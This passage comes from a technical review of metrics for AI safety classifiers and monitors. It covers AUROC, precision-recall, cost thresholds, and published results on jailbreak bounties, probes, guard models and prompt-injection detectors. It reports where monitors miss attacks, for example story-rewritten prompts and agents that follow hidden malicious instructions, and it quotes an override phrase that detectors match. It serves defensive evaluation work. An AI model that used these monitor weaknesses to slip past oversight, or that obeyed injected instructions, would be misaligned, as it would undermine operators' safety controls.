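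The division in the second line is the only difference between AUROC and AUPRC that depends on the classifier. It multiplies the false-positive rate by 100 at a threshold that flags 1% of all examples, and by 2 at one that flags half of them. Correcting an error near the top of the ranking therefore raises AUPRC more than correcting one lower down, while both corrections raise AUROC by the same amount.

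McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms matter most, as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs. They recommend AUROC for comparing models before anyone knows how they will be used, or for screening where a miss would do serious harm. They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with two groups, 5% and 1% positive, choosing changes by their effect on AUPRC mainly helped the first group, and in one version it made the ranking within the second group worse. On four real datasets, the effect was mixed when the groups had similar prevalence and clearer when their prevalence differed more. A developer who selected a safety classifier by AUPRC might neglect languages or user groups in which harm is rare.

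A literature search found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better than AUROC for rare classes. Of these, 144 cited Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve but never claimed that the area under it was the better measure.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Davis and Goadrich, and Saito and Rehmsmeier, assume that the number of false alarms for each case caught matters, as it does to anyone who has to read the flags. McDermott and colleagues are mostly concerned with choosing between models when the use is unknown. On either view, the area under a precision-recall curve is not a good forecast of performance in deployment, because precision depends on prevalence. Saito and Rehmsmeier say that a final test set should ideally have the same class shares as the population, but that those shares are usually unknown. Most safety test sets have class shares far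 from the population's.

Changing the prevalence can even reverse the order of two classifiers. The table returns to the half-spread and double-spread classifiers from the bell-curve model.

| Spread of harmful scores | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | AUPRC, half harmful | AUPRC, 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.98 | 48% | 0.97 | 0.004 |
| Double | 0.95 | 75% | 0.96 | 0.46 |

On a balanced test set, AUPRC slightly favours the first classifier, as AUROC does. Where harm is rare, the second classifier's AUPRC is more than a hundred times higher than the first's. The 0.46 also depends on false-positive rates well below 1 in 10,000, which a test set with a few thousand benign examples cannot measure. Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by publishing recall and false-positive rates at several thresholds, so that each operator can calculate precision at their own prevalence.

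### Choosing a threshold by cost

A precision of 0.5% is not necessarily too low. It depends on what a false alarm costs compared with a miss.

Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. As in Hand's loss formula, the average cost per prompt is

$$C_M\,\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}) + C_F\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

Lowering the threshold slightly raises the false-positive rate by a small amount $d\text{FPR}$ and recall by $d\text{TPR}$. This adds $C_F(1-\pi)\,d\text{FPR}$ in false alarms and saves $C_M\pi\,d\text{TPR}$ in misses. The operator should keep lowering the threshold until the two are equal, which happens where the slope of the ROC curve is

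$$\frac{d\text{TPR}}{d\text{FPR}} = \frac{C_F\,(1-\pi)}{C_M\,\pi}$$

A curve that isn't concave can have this slope at several points, and a curve from real data is a step function with no useful slope. In both cases the operator can calculate the cost at every threshold and choose the threshold where it is lowest.

For bell curves with equal spreads, the slope at threshold $T$ is $e^{\mu T - \mu^2/2}$, where $\mu$ is the harmful mean. Setting this equal to the required slope $r$ gives $T = \mu/2 + (\ln r)/\mu$. Take the classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 ($\mu = 2.326$) and the million prompts with 100 harmful ones. Using invented costs, suppose that a miss costs 1,000 times as much as having a person review one prompt, wrongly blocking a user costs 20 times as much, and a check by a larger model costs a hundredth as much.

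| What a flag does | Cost of a false alarm | Required slope | FPR | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the prompt to a larger model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 43% | 431,000 | 98 |
| Sends it to a person | 1 | 10 | 1.6% | 15,700 | 57 |
| Blocks the user | 20 | 200 | 0.03% | 290 | 13 |

With human review, errors cost about 59,000 units in total, compared with 100,000 without a classifier. Precision is only 0.4%, but review still lowers the total because each catch prevents such a large loss. Blocking every flagged user at the same threshold would bring the total to about 356,000, more than three times the cost without a classifier. Even the best threshold for blocking would reduce the cost by less than 8% compared with having no classifier.

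The calculation assumes that the second check never fails. A reviewer in the position of Axelsson's security officer would probably overlook some of the 57 harmful prompts among nearly 16,000 flags. If reviewers recognised only half of them, flagging a harmful prompt would be worth half as much on average, and the required slope would double. Reading the flags would also take more than 500 hours at two minutes each, so the threshold might depend on how many reviewers are available rather than on the calculated slope.

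McDermott and colleagues reason that when misses are expensive, the operator will use a low threshold, so the top of the ranking matters less. The same equation shows that the best threshold also depends on prevalence. In the human-review example, a miss is 1,000 times as expensive as a false alarm, but the best threshold still flags only 1.6% of benign prompts, because benign prompts are 10,000 times as common as harmful ones. Rarity alone doesn't justify AUPRC, but for given costs it raises the best threshold. On a test set that is half harmful, the same costs would give a required slope of 0.001 and a threshold that flags 96% of benign prompts, so an operator who minimises cost on such a set without adjusting for prevalence will get a useless threshold.

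The costs of errors are hard to quantify. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) argues for at least reporting precision and recall separately instead of as one F-score, because a false block takes reviewer effort, while a missed block lets a violation through. An operator who can give only a range of costs can use the cost curves that Saito and Rehmsmeier describe to plot the lowest achievable cost across that range. Setting a limit on the false-positive rate requires no cost estimates, but it still implies a judgment about costs, because every point on a smooth ROC curve is the best one for some ratio of costs.

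### Messages, conversations and users

A false-positive rate also has to be a share of something. If a classifier checks each message but an alarm closes the conversation, users experience the rate per conversation. With a false-positive rate of $p$ per message and $n$ messages that each trigger an alarm independently, the chance that a harmless conversation triggers at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

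At 1% per message, this is 9.6% for ten messages and 63% for a hundred.

The messages in a conversation are not really independent. A nurse who asks one question about overdoses will probably ask another, and both may score high. Without assuming independence, the rate per conversation must lie between $p$ and $np$ (or 100%, if $np$ exceeds that). For ten messages and $p = 1\%$, the range is 1% to 10%. The rate is 1% if false alarms always come together, so that a conversation has either ten or none, and 10% if no conversation has more than one. Gao points out that a test on separate messages cannot determine where in this range a service falls, however many messages it includes.

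Counting conversations instead of prompts changes the false-positive rate much more than it changes the workload. Suppose the million prompts form 100,000 conversations of ten messages, and each of the 100 harmful prompts is in a different one. If the errors are independent, the classifier flags about 9,550 harmless conversations and 54 harmful ones. These are nearly the same flags grouped differently, so precision is 0.6%, close to the 0.5% for single prompts, and a reviewer would hardly notice the difference. But if each flag closes the conversation, almost a tenth of harmless conversations are cut off, and a developer who reported "1% false positives" would have misled readers.

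An operator who wants at most 1% of harmless ten-message conversations to trigger an alarm could limit the false-positive rate for each message to 0.1%. This works whether or not the errors are independent, but in the bell-curve example it cuts recall on a single harmful message from 50% to 22%. It is usually better to score each conversation by its highest-scoring message and set the threshold on those scores, because this accounts for false alarms that occur together in the same conversation.

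Another option is to act only on repeated flags. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alarm is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. A simple version for a chatbot would act on the second flag in a conversation. If a harmless conversation has ten messages, each with an independent 1% chance of being flagged, it has only a 0.4% chance of reaching two flags. If the flags are not independent, that chance could be as high as 5%, and the rule would mostly affect people who, like the nurse, keep asking about a sensitive subject. The rule would also miss most conversations with only one harmful message.

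### Detection within a false-alarm budget

Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tests whether probes with a high AUROC also work as alarms. Gao set thresholds beforehand for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, with a safety margin for the limited number of calibration examples. The target was at least 80% recall.

The first test used high-stakes inputs from McKenzie and colleagues' Models Under Pressure benchmark. In the second, LASR, the monitor had to predict, before a small Llama model wrote anything, whether the model would refuse a request. The third used AgentDojo, where the monitor had to predict whether an agent would carry out a hidden malicious instruction it had just read. The table gives each monitor's actual false-positive rate and recall on the test data.

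| Test | Monitor reads | AUROC | FPR, 5% budget | Recall | FPR, 10% budget | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| Models Under Pressure | Text and activations | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| LASR | Text and activations | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
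| AgentDojo | Text and activations | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo | Activations, averaged | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |

No monitor reached 80% recall at either budget. On Models Under Pressure, the main problem was the threshold rather than the ranking. With only 69 benign calibration inputs, the safety margin required a very high threshold, so the combined monitor used much less than its false-positive budget. More calibration data would probably have allowed a lower threshold and higher recall. At a false-positive rate of 0.7%, the equal-spread bell-curve model with the same AUROC would give a recall of about 48%, so the monitor's 64.2% is better than its AUROC would suggest. Adding activations helped on the first two tests. Some of the LASR requests had appeared in the training data, but the combined monitor's recall was only slightly lower on those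 that had not.

The AgentDojo figures all depend on what counts as one case. Gao ran each case ten times, because an agent may retry a task, and treated the ten attempts as one unit. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt scores above the threshold, and as detected if any unsafe attempt does, so the same case can count as both. Of the 82 cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both. The resulting false-alarm and detection rates would not apply to an agent that tries once, or to a system that stops the agent at the first alarm.

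Gao repeated the analysis with fewer attempts per case and reset the thresholds each time. At the 5% budget, the text monitor's recall was 36% with one attempt, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. More attempts give a safe case more chances to produce a high score, so the threshold has to rise to stay within the budget. The trend did not appear at the 10% budget. The one-attempt figure comes from only 14 unsafe cases, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

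The monitor with averaged activations, which caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget, raised no false alarms at either budget. Its thresholds were therefore stricter than the test cases required, and a lower threshold might have caught more. At the 10% budget, the other AgentDojo monitors raised false alarms at nearly twice the limit. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a false-alarm rate of 18.7% or more would have been only about 0.2%. The test cases probably differed in some way that raised the scores of safe attempts.

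Gao labels the AgentDojo results as insufficiently supported because the test had two fewer unsafe cases than its preset minimum. The shortfall makes little difference to the result at the 5% budget. If the 38 unsafe cases were independent, we could be 95% confident that a monitor that detected none of them had a true recall below 7.6%. A more serious limitation is that the test covers one seven-billion-parameter agent, one kind of attack and four simulated workplaces. At the 5% budget, every detection came from the Slack workplace, where the text monitor's false-positive rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall. Gao also did not measure the cost of a review or a wrongly stopped task, so the results cannot show whether any of these monitors would be worth running.

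## What developers report about classifiers in use

A company that runs a classifier in a product can count blocked conversations, but without labelled traffic it can't easily tell how many of them were harmless or how much harm got through. Developers therefore publish a mixture of figures, such as refusal rates on real traffic, detection rates on attacks written for a test, and the amount of extra computation the classifier needs. These figures often come from different systems or different data.

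### A 0.38-point rise in refusals

Anthropic's first paper on *Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2025, tests classifiers that guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. On 5,000 conversations sampled at random from Claude.ai, adding the classifiers raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because that count is small, the true increase could be roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

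The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The false-positive rate on single WildChat prompts could not exceed 5%.

The paper measures misses on 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts. The guarded system refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The attempts used techniques that were absent from the classifiers' training data, but they all sought answers to the same ten questions, so they amount to far fewer than 5,681 independent tests. The thresholds were also tuned on jailbreaks from this collection, which may slightly inflate the result.

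In the paper's best-known test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking an early prototype of the classifier system. None of them found a jailbreak that drew reasonably detailed answers to all ten target questions, but the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The abstract describes the system they attacked as an early version but omits the refusal rate. Nobody ran the same test on the later system with the 0.38-point rise.

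Anthropic also ran a sample of the participants' prompts through several configurations of the prototype. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's own safety training and 0.5% of the time with both classifiers added. About one in 28 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded therefore still got through. The 0.5% rate does not mean the classifiers had 99.5% recall, because 86% of the attempts failed without any classifier.

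Like the prototype, a later version of the classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It let through fewer of the test prompts than the prototype did, but the participants had not been trying to beat this version. The paper reports a false-positive rate of about 1.74% for it on Claude.ai traffic, more than four times the rise for chemical weapons alone.

### Why a rise in refusals is not a false-positive rate

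A false-positive rate is a share of benign conversations, and in unlabelled traffic nobody knows which conversations are benign. Let $\pi$ be the share of traffic that is harmful, and let $d^+$ and $d^-$ be the rises in the refusal rate among harmful and benign conversations. The company measures only the total,

$$\Delta = \pi\,d^+ + (1-\pi)\,d^-$$

The model's own refusals complicate this further. The counts below are invented, for 100,000 conversations of which 100 are harmful.

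| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 90 | 510 | 600 |
| Model would have refused these anyway | 50 | 170 | 220 |
| New refusals | 40 | 340 | 380 |

Refusals rise by 0.38 points. Of the new refusals, 40 are correct, so only 0.34% of benign conversations are newly refused. The classifier's false-positive rate is higher, at 0.51%, because it also flags 170 benign conversations that the model would have refused without it. If a company used the same classifier with a more permissive model on the same traffic, refusals would rise by more than 0.38 points.

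If the classifier can only add refusals, the rise in refusals is still a useful upper bound on how many benign conversations it newly blocks. But the rise doesn't measure how many harmful conversations the classifier misses, since one that never flagged anything would produce a rise of zero, the best possible result.

The overall rise in refusals, 0.38 percentage points, is an average that includes people who would never ask about the guarded subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. If chemistry made up 2% of conversations and accounted for all the new refusals, 19% of chemistry conversations would be newly refused, and the overall rise would still be 0.38 points.

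### Anthropic's second system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that uses less compute and guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe reads the model's activations in every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines their logits, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. According to the paper, OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, but with a first stage that screens for dangerous topics instead of jailbreaks.

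Anthropic ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring traffic without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of all queries and fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe forwarded.

Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, which is a fairer baseline for this 0.05% than the earlier 0.38%. The paper compares the 0.05% with the 0.38%, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement, but the 0.38% was a rise in refusals, measured over conversations, for a system with different thresholds and a narrower subject.

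| System | Production refusals | Cost of classifiers (rebuilt version = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attackers' queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 0.038% | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages, no probe | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages, with probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

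The final system refuses about a third less traffic than the older design, but it refuses more than either of the systems in between. Its clearest advantage is its lower cost.

For the first two systems in the table, Anthropic chose thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the same thresholds refused 0.073% and 0.038%. For the third system, Anthropic chose a second-stage threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat when that stage was used alone, and a first-stage threshold loose enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. The paper gives no target for the final system. WildChat has no labels for this purpose, so the 0.1% is a refusal rate, not a nominal false-positive rate.

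The share of flagged queries that were harmless is also unknown. At most a fifth of the flags could be correct if one query in 10,000 were harmful, but all of them could be correct if one in 1,000 were. Anthropic could estimate this share by having people read a random sample of flagged exchanges, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no such review. Misses would be much harder to estimate, because reviewers would have to read a huge number of unflagged exchanges to find a few harmful ones.

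### Jailbreaks found per thousand queries

Anthropic compares how well the systems resist attack by dividing the number of serious jailbreaks by the number of queries that paid attackers sent. A jailbreak counts as serious if it answers more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The final system had 0.005 serious jailbreaks per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the older design.

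This rate measures how much effort a break takes, and recall can't be calculated from it. An attacker may send hundreds of failed drafts before one works, and patient attackers add more queries to the denominator than careless ones. The rate is also based on very few serious jailbreaks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. There is therefore moderate evidence that the final system is harder to break than the older design, and almost no evidence that it is harder to break than the two in between. The bounties, some of the questions and the guarded models also changed between tests.

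Results for the two-stage system without a probe also call for caution. No participant in the bounty programme found one jailbreak that made the system answer every target question in as much detail as an unguarded model would, but expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

The paper comes closest to measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate in a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. The probe nearly matched the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more benign scientific requests.

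### Gemini's weighted errors

Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini uses labelled test sets instead of a refusal rate. Kramár and colleagues tested detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary security work. They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on the validation datasets:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

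The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 2 for false positives on harmless security questions, and 5 for misses. A rise of one percentage point in the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as a rise of ten points in the miss rate. The weights apply to rates, so a single miss can still count for more than a single false positive. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, each miss would count about 1,000 times as much as each ordinary prompt blocked, because ordinary prompts are so much more common.

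The validation data contained only short attacks and short ordinary prompts unrelated to code. The ordinary prompts in the test data were all about code, and the test data also included conversations, jailbreaks and prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The results therefore include any errors caused by applying the threshold to new data, which recall at a threshold refitted on the test data would leave out. The table gives error rates for the probe the researchers selected, for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier, and for a plain linear probe that averages over tokens.

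| Test data | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | |
| Ordinary prompts, short | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary prompts, very long | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% | 8.2% |
| **Misses** | | | |
| Attacks, short | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks, very long | 3.0% | 6.1% | 99.1% |
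| Attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Attacks rewritten by a model | 42.5% | 20.7% | 47.6% |
| **Reported weighted error** | 2.6% | 2.0% | 6.2% |

The separate rows are more useful than the 2.6% weighted error, which doesn't show how much the selected probe's performance varies by type of input. The probe blocks about one in a hundred ordinary prompts and one in nine harmless security conversations, although the second rate appears to come from only 61 conversations. It catches nearly all known jailbreaks but misses more than two-fifths of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

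The published weighted errors match a weight of 2 for misses, not the stated 5. With the stated weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have an error of 3.1% instead of 2.0%, and the selected probe 4.2% instead of 2.6%. The order of some detectors would also change. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower published error than every probe, but with the stated weights its error would be 4.1%, higher than the 3.6% of a variant of the selected probe. According to the paper's text, this variant outperforms all the language models, but Flash has a lower error with either set of weights. The differences among the best detectors are small compared with their error bars.

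The probes' main advantage is again their low cost, less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's. These results also come from test sets. The benign data include samples of real traffic, but the main results do not measure how often the deployed probes flag Gemini's users.

### Guard models at their default verdicts

People who download an open guard model usually have no traffic statistics. They see an F1 score calculated from the model's yes-or-no verdicts at its default setting. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared four such guards with six general language models on the same items from public benchmarks, about 200 from each, half of them harmful. The first two columns of figures below are Hu's averages over six benchmarks. The F1 scores are calculated from those averages, first for a half-harmful test set and then for traffic that is 1% harmful.

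| Model | Benign flagged | Harmful missed | F1, half harmful | F1, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.76 | 0.05 |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but Llama Guard 3 missed a third of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed half. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so some of the items it missed fall outside that policy. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks named after them.

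F1 ranks WildGuard first and ShieldGemma last on the balanced set. At 1% prevalence, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma move to the top, because false alarms then have the largest effect on F1. Neither ranking settles which guard to use, since F1 doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. Hu suggests comparing models by their average loss, which weights each error by its seriousness. At 1% prevalence, if a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, the average loss per item is 0.08 for Llama Guard 3, 0.14 for WildGuard and 0.10 with no guard. If a miss counts as 100, WildGuard has the lowest loss of the four at 0.24, compared with 0.39 for Llama Guard 3 and 1.00 with no guard. These figures apply only to the default verdicts, and a different threshold might reduce the loss for any of the guards.

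The wording of the question can move a general model's default operating point, so a single pair of error rates describes the prompt template as much as the model. Hu asked each model to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to let it pass. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 97% of the safe prompts in XSTest. When Hu swapped the letters, it flagged 33%, and its miss rate rose only from 0% to 3%.

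### When the policy changes

Whether a classifier's verdict is correct can depend on the platform's policy. Ding and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, which human annotators sorted into five tiers of severity. A strict policy treats everything above the lowest tier as harmful, while a loose policy treats only the top two tiers as harmful. Qwen3Guard's stricter built-in mode had an F1 of 82.6% on prompts under the strict policy and 54.8% under the loose one. Choosing a new threshold for the loose policy raised F1 under that policy to 67.1%.

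Much of the remaining gap could come from the lower share of harmful prompts under the loose policy. For that reason alone, the F1 of a classifier with 83% recall and a 17% false-positive rate would fall from 83% to 71%. The F1 of FlexGuard, the researchers' own guard, fell from 84.0% to 78.3% with thresholds chosen for each policy. That is a smaller drop than in this example, so FlexGuard probably separates the most severe prompts well.

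Choosing thresholds to maximise F1 can also produce useless ones. With a threshold chosen for the strict policy, Llama Guard 3's F1 on prompts rose from 48.3% to 66.7%. But a system that flags every prompt also scores 66.7% when half the prompts are harmful, so the new threshold probably flagged them all. On responses under the intermediate policy, WildGuard's F1 fell from 77.5% at its default verdict to 54.5% at the chosen threshold, which is again the score for flagging everything. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold would have revealed the problem, because both would have been 100%.

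## When ranking metrics are the right evidence

AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, which is one reason to prefer it as a headline metric. A badly chosen threshold can make a good classifier look useless, as it did for WildGuard in Ding and colleagues' study. Defenders of AUROC can also argue that users need different thresholds, that the share of harmful examples doesn't affect the result, and that a small test is enough to estimate it.

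### Thresholds are cheaper to fix than rankings

An operator needs some benign prompts and a little computing time to move a threshold. Shire and Kim corrected the false-positive rates of updated probes using 1,000 stored prompts and no training. But if harmful prompts tend to score no higher than benign ones, no threshold will help, and the developer has to change the classifier.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes from one language model to another by describing each input through its angles to a shared set of reference examples, which gives every model's activations the same format. They trained one probe on other models to predict, early in a written solution, whether the answer to a maths problem would be correct. On GPT-OSS-20B, its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. A probe trained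 on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.79, so the model's activations did contain the information needed for this prediction. The transferred probe needed retraining, and resetting its threshold would not have helped.

This argument supports measuring the ranking, but it doesn't justify averaging over every false-positive rate. Recall at 1% FPR also measures the ranking. Retraining can also be quick. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a range of small detectors on 694 prompts, and a full rerun of their experiments took about 40 minutes on a laptop once the data and models were in place. Resetting a threshold is not always possible, as Gao found with only 23 independent benign templates.

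### Users with different limits

The publisher of an open guard model doesn't know whether the model will block users directly or pass suspicious prompts to a second check. A measure tied to one false-positive rate may therefore be irrelevant to most people who download the model.

Two of Akinrele and Gowda's detectors show why a single average doesn't solve this. One is a simple classifier based on which words a prompt contains, and the other is DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task. The researchers tested both on prompt injections mixed with harmless prompts that contain attack-like wording.

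| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 0.923 | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| DeBERTa | 0.878 | 35% | 60% | 64% |

A user who can tolerate 10% false positives should choose the word-based detector, which has the higher AUROC, but a user with a 1% limit would probably do better with DeBERTa. These results are averages over three training splits, and DeBERTa's recall varied a great deal between them. If users have different limits, the publisher can serve them better by reporting recall at several false-positive rates, which adds only one line to a table. AUROC is a reasonable fallback for a reader who has no idea what the limit will be.

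### Test sets with different mixtures

Akinrele and Gowda's data also show the benefit of AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence and so can be compared between test sets with different shares of attacks. Attacks made up 73% of the test set drawn from the same sources as the training data, but only half of the set with attack-like harmless prompts. The word-based detector's AUROC rose from 0.896 on the first set to 0.923 on the second, while its area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.954 to 0.908. The two precision-recall areas aren't comparable, because random scores would get about 0.73 on the first set and 0.50 on the second.

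Unlike F1 and precision, AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of positive examples in a test set, which is a reason to prefer it when comparing results across test sets. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate has the same advantage, so this isn't a reason to choose either one over the other.

### How small a test can be

AUROC's real advantage over recall at a low false-positive rate is statistical. AUROC uses all 40,000 pairs in a test with 200 harmful and 200 benign examples, although the pairs are not independent, because each example appears in 200 of them. A standard formula, named after Hanley and McNeil, allows for this. With $n^+$ harmful examples, $n^-$ benign ones and an AUROC of $A$, the standard error is

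$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n^+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n^--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n^+\,n^-}}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random harmful examples both outscore the same benign one, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random harmful example outscores two benign ones. The formula approximates them as

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

For an AUROC of 0.95, $Q_1$ is 0.905 and $Q_2$ is 0.926. With 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts, the standard error is 0.011, about ten times what 40,000 independent pairs would give. The 95% interval runs from about 0.93 to 0.97. Recall at 1% FPR on the same test could be wrong by more than 20 percentage points, because the threshold depends on the scores of only two benign prompts.

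That precision is less useful than it looks, because recall at false-positive rates below 1% can change AUROC by at most 0.01, which is less than the standard error. Even if the scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.97 would mean recall at 1% FPR between 40% and 65%. That range is narrower than a direct measurement would give, but only because the calculation assumes the shape of the ROC curve.

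The small error also requires enough examples of both kinds. A test set of the same size with 10 harmful and 390 benign examples has a standard error of 0.048. Bakker and Louizos had few unsafe examples when they applied safety probes to newer language models, which gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% to 4.8% of the prompts from one dataset. At those rates, a test set of 200 prompts would contain between two and ten unsafe answers. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC on this dataset was 0.575, with a standard error of 0.126 across three training runs.

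### Whether the two metrics pick the same classifier

If AUROC and recall at a low false-positive rate always ranked classifiers in the same order, the more precise measure would be better for choosing between them. Akinrele and Gowda report both metrics for 16 detectors on four test sets. The last column below gives the rank correlation between the two metrics, calculated from the published averages for 13 of the detectors, leaving out three that nearly duplicate another. "RoBERTa with rules" combines a small fine-tuned language model with hand-written rules that match phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

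| Test set | Benign prompts | Highest AUROC | Highest recall at 1% FPR | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training data | 40 | DeBERTa (0.99) | DeBERTa (74%) | 0.8 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 384 | RoBERTa (0.87) | RoBERTa with rules (46%) | 0.6 |
| Injections and harmless prompts with similar wording | 339 | Word-based (0.92) | DeBERTa (35%) | 0.6 |
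| Standard injection benchmark | 1,993 | RoBERTa (0.84) | RoBERTa with rules (12%) | 0.8 |

Choosing the detector with the highest AUROC would have meant giving up at most two percentage points of recall on three of the test sets and 12 points on the other. In the paper's tables, ranking quality and usefulness in deployment agree fairly well on which detectors are best, although the paper stresses how poorly the first predicts the second.

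AUROC and recall at 1% FPR agree much less for one detector that routes prompts between two simpler ones. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.91, but its recall at 1% FPR was zero on all four test sets. This could happen if many harmful and benign prompts tied for the top score.

Bakker and Louizos's results mostly agree too, but the gaps are wider in recall. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, they trained probes to predict which of two answers a model would choose. Moving the probe to another model lowered average AUROC by 2.8 points and recall at a 10% false-positive rate by 5.0 points. They report larger losses in recall for safety monitoring and for predicting the correct answer.

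A wider gap between AUROC and recall does not necessarily mean that the two metrics disagree. Average AUROC for predicting the correct TruthfulQA answer fell from 0.891 on the original model to 0.725 on others. If scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, that drop alone would cut recall at a 10% false-positive rate from 68% to 33%. Measured recall on the other models was 37.4%, close to what AUROC implied.

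AUROC and recall ranked the methods differently in one case. Bakker and Louizos picked the probe with the best average AUROC on other labelled models, instead of averaging over all the available probes. On TruthfulQA this raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.731 but lowered recall from 37.4% to 34.0%. The gain in AUROC is well within the error of three training runs.

Gao produced a clearer reversal by training one version of the probe for LASR, the refusal-prediction test, to maximise partial AUROC over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. Full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. With the threshold set to target a 10% false-positive rate, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and the actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who selected probes by full AUROC would have rejected the one that performed better at this target.

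Gao had already looked at the test results before trying this, so the improvement might not hold up on new data. A similar version aimed at the 5% budget reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%. The case shows that the two metrics can move in opposite directions, but not that training for a low false-positive rate is generally better.

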